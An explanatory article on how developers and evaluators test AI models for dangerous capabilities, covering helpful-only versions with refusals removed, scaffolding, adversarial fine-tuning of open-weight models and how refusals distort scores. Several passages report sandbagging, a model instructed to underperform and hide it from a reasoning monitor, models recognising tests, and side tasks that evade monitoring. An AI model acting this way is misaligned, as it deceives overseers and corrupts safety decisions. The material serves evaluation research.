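# Task-specific and helpful-only fine-tuning in dangerous-capability evaluations

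## Why do evaluators test versions of a model that nobody will be given?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could substantially help someone cause severe harm, or cause it by acting on its own. Most concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or long stretches of autonomous work, including AI research. Developers run them before releasing a model, often with help from government institutes and independent research groups. Much of the testing uses versions of the model that the public never receives, because developers train the public version to decline many of the tasks in the tests.

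The danger a model poses depends on who has it. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, a skill is dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible route to harm, and how much it weakens that constraint depends on what the actor already has. An explanation of uranium enrichment might save time for a state that owns centrifuges but is of little use to someone without them. Test scores also measure harm only indirectly. CSIS cites a study in which nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial of mid-2025 models, in which 153 people attempted multistage work in a laboratory, found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed it.

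### How a score reaches a release decision

Developers set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which their own safety policies call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each tracked domain, and OpenAI (2026) still describes the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. It is Critical if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before it is deployed, while a Critical model needs them during development.

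OpenAI's staff run automated tests, each with a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a threshold, and compile the results into a report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reads the report. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for slower and deeper work such as expert probing or laboratory studies. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

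Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a comparable pair of thresholds for biology and chemistry. The lower threshold is about helping people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher one is about helping stronger actors, such as expert-backed teams, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final determination, based on risk reports that the company publishes every three to six months.

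OpenAI and Anthropic take precautions without waiting for proof that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the document of test results that accompanied the July release, treats all three models in the family as High in both cybersecurity and biology. A month later, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model passes the lower biology threshold. It applied the matching protections anyway, including automated filters on requests and security against theft of the model.

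The finding that changes what a developer may do is usually that a model falls short of the threshold. A company needs evidence of this to release the model without the heavier safeguards, so the main error to guard against is a low score from a model that could have done the task.

### Refusals, training and tools

Refusals are the most obvious source of that error. A developer first trains a model on an enormous body of text, which sets its parameters (or weights), the numbers that determine how it responds. Fine-tuning is further, usually much shorter, training that adjusts those numbers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, and the training reinforces those that score well. Developers use both methods to turn a text predictor into an assistant that refuses harmful requests. Someone with the right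 access can also use them to remove the refusals, or to train the model in virology or hacking.

The released model has been trained to refuse some requests, so it may decline to answer a test question about a pathogen. The grader records a refusal as a failure, whether or not the model knows the answer. Evaluators therefore test a helpful-only model, a version that either never had refusal training or was later trained to stop refusing.

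Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the fully trained model refused a test of running an online influence campaign, which left its ability unknown. The helpful-only version attempted the work but stayed well below the level needed to run such an operation autonomously. In the Mythos 5.1 tests, Anthropic took several biology scores from an earlier helpful-only version because refusals would have lowered them.

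A model can also fail because it lacks tools. Scaffolding is the program around a model that lets it act as an agent. It passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, keeps notes when a task involves more text than the model can handle at once, and prompts the model for the next step. A model that can only answer in a chat window can't run the code it has written or detect that the code crashed.

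Elicitation is any effort to get a model's best performance, whether by prompting, tools, repeated attempts or training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score evaluators measured and the score that more or better elicitation would reach. In its March 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, classes refusals as "spurious" failures, along with software bugs that cut off the task instructions. A small fix removes these failures, and they reveal almost nothing about the model's underlying ability. Faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept is more informative because it has no obvious fix.

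### METR's three reasons

The same guidelines contain three reasons for measuring what a model can reach with further work, instead of testing it exactly as it stands.

One reason is that other people may fine-tune the model. The developer may publish the weights, a thief may steal them, or an employee may modify the model. A test of the unmodified version would then have measured a different model from the one these people are using.

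Evaluators also struggle to set an upper limit on what clever prompting can get a model to do, even if the weights never leave the developer's control. A widely deployed model has a great many users, and some of them will try approaches that never occurred to an evaluation team with a deadline and limited ideas. METR makes the same point about tooling.

The last reason is that an outside evaluator may suspect the developer of tuning the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the relevant ability. Such tuning is harder to do successfully if the evaluator actively works to raise the score. A related worry is sandbagging, where the model itself deliberately performs below its ability, which also produces a low score while leaving the ability intact.

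These reasons justify different tests for different models. If a developer is about to publish the weights, the prospect that others will modify the model is enough to justify fine-tuning it for tests before release. For a model behind good security, the difficulty of bounding what prompts can draw out of it probably matters more, and that is a stronger reason to remove refusals and build good tools than to train the model on the domain. Distrust of the model would justify fine-tuning even if no outsider will ever have access to it. METR had not yet run a full evaluation by its guidelines and described its recommendations as informed guesses. The case for testing beyond the released model largely holds despite this, since it depends more on who can get access to a model than on any experimental result. The guidelines do not settle how much each kind of extra work adds to a score, which has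 to be measured.

### Four test conditions and the people they stand for

The versions that evaluators test can be roughly ranked by how much freedom they give the evaluators with the model. Each version puts the evaluators in a position similar to that of some real person outside the laboratory.

| Test condition | What the evaluators have | Whose position it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Released model with prompting | The product with its refusals, and the best prompts they can find | An ordinary user of the chat product or the API (the interface through which customers' software sends requests) |
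| Helpful-only model with prompting | A version with little or no tendency to refuse | A user with a reliable way around refusals, or a customer who can fine-tune them away |
| Helpful-only model with scaffolding | The same version with tools, memory and repeated steps | A skilled team with that access, or a thief who runs the stolen weights without further training |
| Model with task-specific fine-tuning | A version with further training on tasks from the domain under test | A customer with fine-tuning access, a thief who can pay for training, an insider, or anyone holding open weights |

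The correspondence is looser than the table makes it look. An API user can also write scaffolding, and a prompt that reliably defeats refusals (a jailbreak) brings that user close to the second row. Developers also sometimes release a less restricted version to some users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model that Anthropic offers to everyone as Fable, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and to organisations that pass a vetting process as Mythos. Mythos is still not a helpful-only model. Mythos 5.1 came without Fable's safeguards, but refusals were still a problem in its biology tests.

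A customer with fine-tuning access typically sends training examples to the developer, who trains a private copy of the model. The customer can change how the model behaves but never holds the weights, so the developer can screen the examples and withdraw the service. OpenAI lists both opening fine-tuning access to an existing model and releasing weights among the changes that can require a new evaluation.

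Someone who steals a model's weights can fine-tune it without the developer's restrictions, though the training still takes skill and money. In its example protocol for evaluating autonomous AI, also from March 2024, METR treats a person who steals the weights and then prompts or fine-tunes the model as a sufficient starting point for a catastrophe, even if the model doesn't escape or form goals of its own. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry begin to address theft at the lower biology threshold and modified weights at the higher one. By the threshold for AI that can automate research, they also cover teams backed by top-tier states and a company's own most privileged insiders, including the chief executive.

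Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the extreme case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, warns in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that users can strip the safeguards from such a model quickly and cheaply, and that the developer cannot roll back the release. A company that keeps its weights private can add filters, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it loses those options once the weights are public. The institute therefore calls worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step before open release. OpenAI did this for its open-weight gpt-oss models by trying to train the larger one to reach its High capability threshold, as a malicious actor might. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, limited to changes OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days.

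OpenAI commits to testing with the strongest system settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best scaffolding available at the time, which is roughly the third row. It gives the release of weights as its example of when to add fine-tuning. For a model the developer intends to keep closed, stopping at the third row is reasonable if theft is very unlikely. But METR's first reason includes stolen weights and meddling employees, so a developer who stops there is relying on its security team to guard against both.

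### When a score becomes an upper bound

Suppose that a helpful-only model with good tools solves 40% of a set of tasks, and that the developer would start to worry at 60%. If the successes were genuine, and not lucky guesses or memorised answers, the model can solve at least 40% of the tasks. It might solve more with better prompting, tools or training, so the measured score is a lower bound on what is possible.

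The developer wants to know the highest score a particular actor could get from the model, given that actor's skill, budget and access to it. The evaluators know only the scores they got with the elicitation efforts they tried. Their best score is an upper-bound estimate for that actor if it is at least as high as any score the actor could reach, and someone has to make the case that it is. In the example, 40% might be a fair upper bound for a customer who can only write prompts, but it can't be treated as one for a thief with a training budget until someone has tried the training.

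OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the company's policy, responds that evaluations do give a lower bound, but that their whole point is to bound capabilities from above. Both are right. A single test can establish only a lower bound, but a company that releases a model because it scored below a threshold is treating the score as an upper bound, and should explain why the model's capabilities don't exceed it.

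Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* outlines a way to argue that adversaries could not get a dangerous result out of a model. The developer has its own team stand in for the feared adversary, and compares their labour and skill to check that the team is at least as capable. A hundred full-time contractors, for instance, probably outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and are probably better at the work. If the contractors cannot get a dangerous result out of the model, the terrorists presumably cannot either. This argument covers only what people might do with the model. Whether the model might behave differently outside the test is a harder question that needs its own kind of argument.

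The estimate holds only for an actor with a stated level of resources. METR designed its autonomy protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. The raw score may well cover a criminal group with less than that, but it does not cover a state programme with a hundred times the money. To account for this, METR adjusts the score upwards for additional months of elicitation before comparing it with any threshold. It also envisages separate thresholds for holding a model's weights, using the model internally, deploying it and building a more powerful successor, since each exposes the model to different people and different kinds of further work.

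The estimate also becomes less reliable over time, because better scaffolding and training methods keep appearing and no developer's team can match everyone who will ever publish one. Redwood Research suggests forecasting the improvements and repeating the evaluation as methods advance. This works while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can still add restrictions after a bad result. For an open-weight model, the estimate has to account at release for fine-tuning methods that do not exist yet.

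## How is a helpful-only model obtained, and what does removing refusals change?

Ideally, a helpful-only model would differ from the released model only in its willingness to answer. In practice, some other differences remain. These are usually small, but in one recent case they are relevant to the reasons a developer gave for placing its model below a threshold.

### Leaving refusals out, or training them away

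Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training. Refusal training, which Anthropic calls harmlessness training, is only one part of that process, so a developer can keep a snapshot that has learned to follow instructions and use tools but not to refuse requests. If refusal training is mixed with other training, the developer can run a separate branch without it. Such a snapshot has often missed some of the later training, so it may be weaker or clumsier than the released model in ways unrelated to refusals. Outsiders normally can't use this method because they don't have the snapshots.

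The alternative starts from the finished model. The developer gives it requests it would normally refuse, a grader scores answers that comply more highly, and reinforcement learning makes those answers more common. The model keeps what it learned late in training unless the extra training damages it, so the developer has to check that its general ability has not declined. This method also more closely imitates what an attacker with the weights would do.

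OpenAI used this method to make a helpful-only version of gpt-oss in August 2025, before trying to train it in biology and hacking. Refusals fell to near 0% and general science scores held up, which shows that removing refusals had not made the model less capable in general. The scores are weaker evidence about the topics the model used to refuse, where it could comply with every request and still give thin answers.

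A developer can also combine the two routes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes the helpful-only version as an earlier snapshot. It also describes the helpful-only variants as having had their safeguards "trained away". Most likely, Anthropic took a snapshot from partway through training and then trained it to comply.

Many products now include classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and can still limit what users get after the model's own refusals are removed. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but when its cybersecurity classifier detects a risky request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, and someone who tested only the public product would have measured Opus 4.8's cyber abilities instead of those of the newer model. Safeguards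 can also affect ordinary benchmark scores. The Fable scores in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* come from runs with safeguards on unless otherwise noted.

Refusals can also change quickly while a model's knowledge stays the same. In late October 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received several variants of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra that shared one underlying checkpoint but had different safeguards. One unreleased variant, called "railfree", had no biological safeguards in the model or around it. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with its classifiers off but its refusal training in place rarely refused requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Scores on that test would have fallen sharply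 between the two variants, though there's no reason to think the model had forgotten any biology.

### Splitting the gain in two

Suppose the released model refuses a share *r* of the questions in a test and answers the rest with accuracy *a*. If the grader marks refusals as wrong, the released model scores (1 − *r*)*a*. A helpful-only model that attempts every question with the same accuracy scores *a*. If training on the domain then raises the accuracy to *a′*, the total gain over the released model is

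*a′* − (1 − *r*)*a* = *ra* + (*a′* − *a*).

The term *ra* is the gain from removing refusals, and *a′* − *a* is the gain from task-specific fine-tuning.

For example, a released model that refuses 60% of the questions and gets half of the others right (*r* = 0.6, *a* = 0.50) scores 0.20. The helpful-only version scores 0.50. If fine-tuning then raises accuracy to 0.55, the total gain is 0.35, and 0.30 of that comes from removing refusals. Someone who measured only the released and fine-tuned models would see the score nearly triple and might credit the domain training with all of it. A fine-tuning experiment therefore needs a helpful-only baseline to show how much of the gain comes from learning virology and how much from no longer refusing.

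The calculation assumes that the refused questions are no harder than the others. Let *b* be the accuracy the model would have on the refused questions if it tried them. The helpful-only score is then (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*, and removing refusals adds *rb* instead of *ra*. If *b* is only 0.25 in the example, the helpful-only model scores 0.35, and domain training accounts for more of the total gain (0.20) than removing refusals does (0.15).

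The assumption could be wrong in either direction. The questions closest to weapons work may also be the most specialised, which would make *b* lower than *a*. Or the model may refuse easy questions because they contain alarming words, which would make *b* higher. Running a helpful-only model on the whole test makes the assumption unnecessary, provided that the helpful-only model is as capable as the released one.

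### Counting refusals as correct answers

OpenAI uses a simpler method for some of its biology tests. It runs the released model, detects refusals automatically and counts each as a success. In the notation above, the adjusted score is (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*. No helpful-only model could beat that score by answering the refused questions, because they all count as successes already.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives both scores for its four tests of High capability in biology. In the table, the share of questions refused and the accuracy on the remaining questions are calculated from those two scores, assuming that every refusal initially scored zero. The threshold is the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

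| Test | Refusals marked wrong | Share refused | Accuracy on the rest | Refusals marked right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 55.8% | 7.3% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 4.0% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 26.7% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 15.0% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

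How refusals are scored changes the result only on the test of tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. Astra's scores on the 60 questions correspond to 38 right answers, 6 wrong answers and 16 refusals. The threshold was 48 right answers, so Astra would have had to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right. Guessing among four options would get about 4 right, while matching its accuracy on the questions it answered would get about 14. Astra therefore probably has the ability the test measures, and a grader who marked refusals as wrong would have missed it. OpenAI treats the model as High in biology.

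The method is most useful for the test on published protocols, where Astra scored below the threshold. Even with every refusal counted as correct, Astra reaches only 45.4%, well short of the 54% threshold. Refusals therefore cannot explain the low score, and OpenAI didn't need a helpful-only model to show this.

The adjusted score can go up when a model refuses more, and a model that refused everything would get 100%. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to its safety training. The adjusted score is therefore a poor way to compare the abilities of successive models.

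OpenAI calls it a conservative upper bound on performance. That is fair if someone only removes the refusals, but training could raise performance above the bound because it can also improve the answers to questions the model already attempts. The method also depends on the refusal detector. If the detector misses a deliberately vague answer, the grader records it as an ordinary mistake.

In its own tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI also reports, SecureBio left out the refused questions. This third way of handling refusals gives the accuracy *a* directly. A pre-release version scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, which OpenAI uses for the first row of the table. The calculation from OpenAI's own run gives 60.2%, but the two organisations tested the model separately and may have used different settings. Leaving out refusals gives a reasonable estimate of ability if the refused questions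 resemble the others, but it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound.

### Running both versions on the same test

For the Critical threshold in biology, which concerns new threats, OpenAI reports scores for both the released model and a helpful-only model on three of the four current tests. On a test of predicting how small changes to a human protein affect its function, the released model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only model 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. On a test of interactions between viruses and the cells they infect, the released model scored 0.42 and the helpful-only model 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. The third test involves predicting how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve, and lower scores are better. The released model scored 13.13 and the helpful-only model 12.58, against a threshold of 9.40.

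Removing refusals changed little on these tests, and in the protein test the helpful-only model did slightly worse. OpenAI uses these tests as stand-ins for dangerous design work, but the tasks are mostly harmless prediction problems, so the released model probably had little reason to refuse them. When *r* is close to zero, removing refusals can hardly raise the score. The remaining difference in scores comes from the difference in ability between the two versions of the model, plus noise. For the protein test OpenAI reports the higher of the two scores, which is a sensible precaution when the helpful-only version might be the weaker one.

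Gaps of a few points can have causes other than refusal removal. When Anthropic updated the software for its version of SecureBio's virology test in 2026, the score of Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and that of Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't regard the changes as meaningful. The differences between OpenAI's two versions on the protein and virus tests are about as small, so they don't support any conclusion about how removing refusals affects ability. Both versions do score far below OpenAI's thresholds.

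### The refusals that remain

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for biological and chemical risk with two versions of the model. It used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for the tests most likely to provoke refusals: expert red teaming (specialists trying to get dangerous help out of the model), uplift trials (experiments on how much the model improves people's plans) and the automated tests on known biological weapons. It used the final model for the automated tests on designing new biological sequences, where refusals were not a problem, and for an exercise in which biologists used the model to defend a crop against an engineered disease. Anthropic never compared the two versions directly, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

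The helpful-only snapshot still had some tendency to refuse. To see how much this mattered, Anthropic had another Claude model score 2,440 test transcripts, 1,700 of them from the helpful-only snapshot, for refusals, deliberate errors and halfhearted help. Only nine transcripts scored high enough for a researcher to check by hand, and eight of those came from the helpful-only snapshot. In six of the eight, the snapshot considered in its reasoning whether to refuse, then decided to make a real effort.

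The other two came from a test in which the model designs DNA fragments that could get past the screening of DNA orders. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not try too hard to make the designs evade detection. Anthropic could not tell whether this made the designs worse. Fragments that evade detection better are harder to assemble correctly, and models make similar compromises just to complete the task. But the stated motive was to avoid doing harm, and a model with that motive could hold back elsewhere.

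In some transcripts from the screening test, the helpful-only model also identified the task as an evaluation, and in one it gave this as part of its justification for helping. This would be a serious problem in a test of whether a model behaves well, but it matters less in a capability test, where evaluators want the model's best work and care less about why it helps.

The hesitation appeared in eight of 1,700 transcripts, less than 0.5%, and Anthropic thinks it is unlikely to have had a significant effect. It saw no refusals or materially worse work in these cases. The helpful-only model also tends to point out the limitations of its own answers, so Anthropic expects that an expert working with it would easily notice and overcome any reluctance. Several of the results Anthropic relied on most also came from harmless tasks, such as the crop exercise.

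The argument about experts is convincing for red teaming, where a person can rephrase a request or complain about a poor answer. It doesn't apply to automated tests, where nobody can push back. Small refusal rates can also add up over a long task. If a model has a 5% chance of refusing at each of twenty steps, and one refusal ends the attempt, it will finish only about 36% of the time. Refusals at a small fraction of steps can therefore cause failure on a large fraction of tasks, though the reviewed transcripts give no sign of anything close to this for Mythos 5.

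A transcript review can also detect only what the model writes down. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, but nearly all of those that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately got wrong. Mythos 5 received no such instructions, and it hesitated openly. Anthropic's review is therefore good evidence against frequent open reluctance, but much weaker evidence against concealed reluctance.

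Anthropic also ran a lighter version of its usual behavioural audit on the helpful-only model, with about 1,450 simulated investigations. It found few changes in how often the model took harmful actions on its own initiative. The largest shifts were in the model's apparent wellbeing and in the consistency between its stated views and its actions. For example, the model would say that an AI should not assist with a harmful request and then assist with it. The additional training seems to have changed the model's behaviour more than its stated opinions, which would explain why traces of refusal continue to appear in its reasoning.

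### Poor calibration and the Mythos 5.1 decision

The helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic tested later in the summer, had similar problems. Anthropic reports that it occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. A review of 500 of its transcripts found no sign of deliberate underperformance, but it did find one case in which the model formatted a tool command incorrectly and then produced gibberish. Ordinary failures like this can also lower a score. Anthropic's summary attributes all the results to the final snapshot, but its description of the tests attributes several scores to the earlier helpful-only one.

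Poor calibration may be the more important defect. A well-calibrated model's expressed confidence matches how likely it is to be right. Experts who tested a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 found that its plans were optimistic and that it readily revised them when challenged. Some of its numbers were wrong by a factor of ten, and others turned out to be guesses. Users with enough expertise caught these errors, but less expert users carried them forward. Anthropic saw some of the same problems in Mythos 5.1 itself, but warns that they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only variant.

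That warning matters for the risk decision. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach its higher biology threshold, the one for models that can replace rare experts in developing new weapons. It cited four main weaknesses: few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration, and mistakes that take real expertise to catch. The last two resemble the red teamers' complaints. If the helpful-only variant is worse in these respects than the final model, part of the case for Anthropic's conclusion rests on a fault of the test version.

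It's only a part, since the final model has the same faults to some degree and the other two weaknesses don't depend on calibration. But an error in this direction is the worst kind for a safety test. It might also help explain why the biology experts who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 equal to Mythos 5 or lower, although Anthropic describes it as modestly more capable in this area. The experts had generally used helpful-only snapshots of each model, so a difference between the snapshots could have hidden a small improvement. Chance could also have hidden it, because the panel was small.

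Anthropic could check this with fairly little effort by giving both versions the tests that neither refuses, such as the sequence-design tasks. Any gap in the scores would then come from a difference in ability or care rather than from refusals. OpenAI's paired scores are already a rough check of this kind.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI test now

Both companies choose the model version based on how likely a domain is to provoke refusals. The table covers Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

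| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological threats | Earlier helpful-only snapshot for red teaming and for many automated scores | Released model, with refusals counted as successes |
| New biological threats | Final model for the automated design tests | Released and helpful-only models on most current tests |
| Cybersecurity | Final Mythos model, without Fable's additional safeguards | No helpful-only version mentioned |
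| AI research | Final Mythos model | No helpful-only version mentioned |

For Mythos 5, Anthropic says that its AI research tests can generally run on the ordinary model without refusals. That is plausible, since debugging a training run looks like everyday programming. Cybersecurity is less clear-cut, because developers train models to refuse requests such as writing a working software attack. Refusals could not have changed the outcome for Astra, because OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity anyway. The omission would matter more for a model that scored just below a cyber threshold.

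The helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 took an influence-campaign test that Claude Opus 5 had refused, and it scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and its targets are simulated people. Once refusals were removed, the test's limitations became the main obstacle to interpreting the score.

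Neither Anthropic's description of its biology tests for Mythos 5 nor OpenAI's for Astra mentions training the model further on biology. OpenAI says it tried methods including prompting and scaffolding, and that other methods, including fine-tuning, could draw out more capability than its tests did.

Anthropic did train Mythos 5 for a different kind of test, which measures whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model detecting it. The training used successful examples from another set of tasks, and the main test was held out. This raised the success rate from near zero, but by less than an optimised prompt, which raised it to 9.2%. The trained model also declined the side task more often than it had before training. Fine-tuning on a dangerous skill can evidently increase refusals, so *r* needs measuring both before and after training.

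The lack of biology training matters most for Mythos 5, because Anthropic considers it near the border of its higher biology threshold. Anthropic also thinks a determined, highly sophisticated state actor could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights, though it doesn't believe such actors are currently prioritizing this. The relevant score for a thief with a state's budget is *a′*, but Anthropic's published biology results for Mythos 5 include only *a*.

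## How is a model fine-tuned on a dangerous domain without teaching it the test?

To measure *a′*, the accuracy after training on the domain, evaluators must train the model on the skills that the test covers. The score understates the accuracy an attacker could reach if the training material has too little in common with the test. But if the material is too similar, the model learns the answers, and its score is a poor measure of its ability on anything else.

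The fullest published example is OpenAI's study of the larger gpt-oss model (hereafter gpt-oss). In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) applied a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning to a nearly finished copy of the model in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third domain OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to High there and they doubted that a little extra training would change this.

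### Choosing whom to imitate

Evaluators first decide which adversary the training should imitate. OpenAI imagines one with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, a way to collect training data in the dangerous domain, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. It also assumes this adversary could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, because anyone who could would have little need for OpenAI's weights.

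Money alone does not explain that limit. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that is about $4 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. The adversary probably lacks expertise, data and the money for the failed runs that come before a successful one.

OpenAI allowed for a high level of skill by using its own most effective training methods, which few outsiders could match. It is harder to tell whether it also allowed for a high level of effort, because Wallace and colleagues don't report how much computing power their training runs used.

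Skill at training models is also different from knowledge of the domain. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which summarises its in-house checklist, separates malicious actors by technical ability, domain expertise and access to computing. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about novices, so the extra expertise looks like a safety margin.

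The margin disappears if somebody else does the training and publishes the result. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, which a novice can download. METR points out a related case that the study didn't cover. A biology start-up might heavily retrain the model for legitimate purposes, then release the weights for others to build on.

### Gathering tasks and choosing a training method

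Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, so training a model on ordinary science or security work can also make it more dangerous. For biology, OpenAI combined public question sets, in-house data, material for training web browsing, and the data it used to remove refusals. It also made a set of laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes, because in early experiments the model trailed human experts most at finding such mistakes.

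The cybersecurity training set was 264 capture-the-flag challenges, contest puzzles where the solver breaks into a practice system or program to find a hidden string of text called the flag. These are convenient for training because a computer can check the answer.

Supervised fine-tuning needs good example answers, so a person or another model must already be able to do the task. Reinforcement learning needs only tasks and a way to grade attempts, but the model must succeed at least occasionally or there is nothing to reinforce. OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning, using the same system that trains its reasoning models, because this improves a model's skills while largely preserving how it reasons. Since gpt-oss had already received a lot of this training, Wallace and colleagues expected targeted gains and no dramatic change in general ability.

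OpenAI also tried supervised fine-tuning in cybersecurity. An internal predecessor of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, solved some of the training challenges, and gpt-oss learned to imitate the successful solutions. Text written by one model can be an awkward fit for another, so in a second version gpt-oss first reworded the solutions. Neither version helped. This is weak evidence against supervised fine-tuning in general, since both versions used one model's solutions to a fairly small set of challenges.

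### Supplying tools and choosing a snapshot

A model should train with the tools it will have in the test, because using them well is a skill. In OpenAI's biology training, gpt-oss alternated between reasoning, searching the web and reading what it found. In the cybersecurity training, it had a browser and a command line with standard security software. All the training and testing used the model's highest reasoning setting.

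Training produces a series of snapshots, and the last one is not always the best. A model that keeps practising the same 264 puzzles may memorise them, so that its score on the training tasks keeps rising while its score on new tasks falls. Developers check the snapshots against a validation set, a separate group of tasks used only to decide when to stop. OpenAI used Cybench, a public collection of capture-the-flag challenges, as its validation set after removing the few that overlapped with its other sets.

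Choosing a snapshot by its score on the final test would be easier, but it would reward luck. Suppose there are ten snapshots, and each has a 40% chance of solving any given task in a test of 100 tasks. Their scores will scatter around 40% with a standard deviation of

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points. The best of ten such scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning snapshot will score around 47% or 48% even though it is no better than the others. A validation set avoids this because the luck that helped a snapshot win there does not carry over to the final test.

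In a safety test, overstating a model's ability is less dangerous than understating it, but it still makes the model look better than rivals that got only one try. Wallace and colleagues describe no separate validation set for biology and do not explain how they chose the final biology snapshot.

### Measuring on tasks the model has not seen

The final measurement uses a held-out test, which is kept out of training and all decisions about training. OpenAI trained on the high school, collegiate and uncategorised challenges and held out the professional ones. It also tested the model on five simulated computer networks, where an attack takes a sequence of steps.

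Holding out the hardest challenges keeps the training and test sets well separated, but the model never trains on tasks as hard as the test. A real attacker would have no reason to leave out the professional challenges, which are also public. OpenAI could have trained on a random half of them and tested on the rest. That would have been closer to what an attacker would do, but the test would have been smaller and noisier. In its checklist, AISI tells researchers to watch for both leakage of test material into training and differences between the training and test tasks.

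In biology, OpenAI wrote a new test, TroubleshootingBench, whose answers the model could not have memorised from the web. Scientists with PhDs wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online, introduced a mistake into each and described what went wrong as a result. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps. The test has 52 procedures with three questions each. More than a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still listed it among the checks on a life-science model.

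### Sorting the failures that remain

Even a well-trained model will fail some test tasks, and a few of those failures may have trivial causes. METR designed its elicitation guidelines to address this problem. Evaluators first work on a development set, whose tasks they can study and try to solve by any reasonable means. They look at why the model fails, fix what they can and repeat. They can stop once they have removed the trivial failures and dealt with all other major kinds of failure, or with the five most important if new kinds keep appearing. Then they run the test set and handle each failure according to its category.

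| Category | Example | On the development set | At test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds | Remove the cause | Fix it and rerun, correct that step and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to improve it with training or better scaffolding | Let the failure stand |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of its text allowance | Find a reasonable fix, or decide to correct such cases by hand | Let the failure stand after a general fix, or correct it if that was the decision |

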